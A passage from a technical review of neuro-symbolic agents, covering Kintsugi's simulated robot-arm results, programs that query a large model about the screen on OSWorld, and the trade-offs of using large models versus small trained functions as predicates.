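Cao and colleagues also tested Kintsugi on simulated robot arms. It succeeded in 98.3% of 2,500 attempts at 50 MetaWorld tasks, 1,997 of 2,000 attempts in four planning domains, and 68 of 75 attempts on RoboSuite. These results show that the rules can coordinate many different skills, but the simulator supplied exact object positions and people supplied the skills. The "held-out" MetaWorld attempts used new random starting positions for the same tasks, and Cao and colleagues did not compare Kintsugi with another agent in these tests.

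The clearest failure was a RoboSuite task in which the arm had to insert a frame into a stand and hang a tool on it. The arm failed all five attempts. Some edits brought the frame closer to the stand, but none completed the task, so Kintsugi rejected them. With the available skills, the arm couldn't reliably keep the frame in position while hanging the tool. In another simulator, the arm opened a cabinet door in at most two of 20 attempts, even after Kintsugi tried 38 edits, because its motor controller was too limited for better rules to help.

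The small number of attempts is another weakness. In a task with two nuts, a fixed order of assembly solved the task from one starting position but caused it to fail from another. When a test has only five starting positions, an edit can pass because it happens to suit one of them.

### Programs that ask a model about the screen

In ALFWorld, a fixed sentence reveals that a cabinet is closed. A computer screen has no such sentence for most of what a program needs to know. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, therefore write programs for repetitive office tasks that ask a large model about the screen while they run. One program turns the background of every slide in a presentation blue. In simplified form, it is:

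```
set_all_backgrounds("blue")
click("File menu")
if state_satisfies("menu shows Reload"):
    click("Reload")
if not state_satisfies("slide is solid blue"):
    click("File menu") ...
```

Most of this is ordinary code. `click` uses a vision model to find a button from its description. `state_satisfies` sends the screenshot and a condition to Gemini 3 Flash, which answers yes or no. The condition is in effect a predicate with a whole sentence as its name and a large model as its valuation function.

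The system converts a recording of an agent doing the task into a program, then runs the program and repairs it. The first version of the slide program pressed Ctrl+A to select all the slides, but only one turned blue. A language model acting as judge reported that the keypress had no effect, and a coding model rewrote the program. Unlike Kintsugi, the system doesn't use the benchmark's scoring during repairs. The coding model also rewrites the whole program instead of adding a typed entry, so its changes are harder to review.

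Suh and colleagues ran each program three times on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. They compared the programs with agents that plan every step from scratch.

| Model and method | Average success | Success in all three runs | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, planning | 55.9% | 34.6% | $0.48 | 286 s |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, program | 53.6% | 50.4% | $0.007 | 56 s |
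| Claude Opus 5, planning | 74.1% | 68.4% | $2.09 | 353 s |
| Claude Opus 5, program | 72.9% | 72.0% | $0.010 | 103 s |

The programs were slightly less successful on average, but they were more consistent and far cheaper. Across OSWorld and a benchmark of scientific software, the savings covered the cost of creating a program after 3 to 27 runs.

These programs ran on the same tasks they were built for. In a stricter test, the system had access only to variants of a task, with different values or a different starting state, and the program then had to complete the original task. It succeeded in all three runs on 22 of 40 tasks when the variants had different values, and on 21 of 35 when they had a different starting state. AutoRPA, a similar method, succeeded on 15 and 18. This is better evidence of transfer than Kintsugi's ALFWorld score, because the original task was not used in the repair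 process.

The method did worse on OSWorld-V2, where tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average. The programs fully completed 16.8% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4% for the planning agent. The programs averaged 970 lines and made mistakes when they had to recompute values that the agent had read off the screen.

### A large model or a small trained function

A large model's main advantage as a predicate is that it needs no training for the task. "Slide is solid blue" takes one line to write, whereas a function like GRAIL's `left_of_ladder` needs an object detector, millions of steps of play and a training signal. Reward doesn't change the large model either, so the predicate's meaning can't drift as it did for some of GRAIL's predicates.

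But it can still be wrong, and its errors are hard to notice. In one image-editing task, a condition check returned an empty answer, so the program skipped the step that exported the image. The judge that identifies the first faulty step isn't given the answers to condition checks, and it picked the wrong step.

Suh and colleagues don't report how often `state_satisfies` is right. The closest evidence comes from an optional safeguard that uses a model to check, before each action, whether it makes sense given what is on the screen. They tested the safeguard by running working programs from unexpected starting states, which produced 24 actions that it should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let 17 of them through. Qwen3.8-27B let six through, but it interrupted between 9% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting. Judging a whole action is harder than checking whether a menu is open,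 so checks of simple conditions are probably more reliable.

A small function such as a GRAIL predicate is also easier to inspect, because a person can plot it in full, while nobody can check a large model on every possible screenshot. The large model's yes-or-no answer also has no gradient for training to use. The safeguard comes closer to a soft truth value, because it uses the probability of "no" and a threshold that people can adjust.

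A large model is too slow for some uses. The safeguard took about 1.5 seconds per check, which is acceptable in office software. But GRAIL's second training stage has 60 million steps, and one such check per step, run sequentially, would take almost three years.
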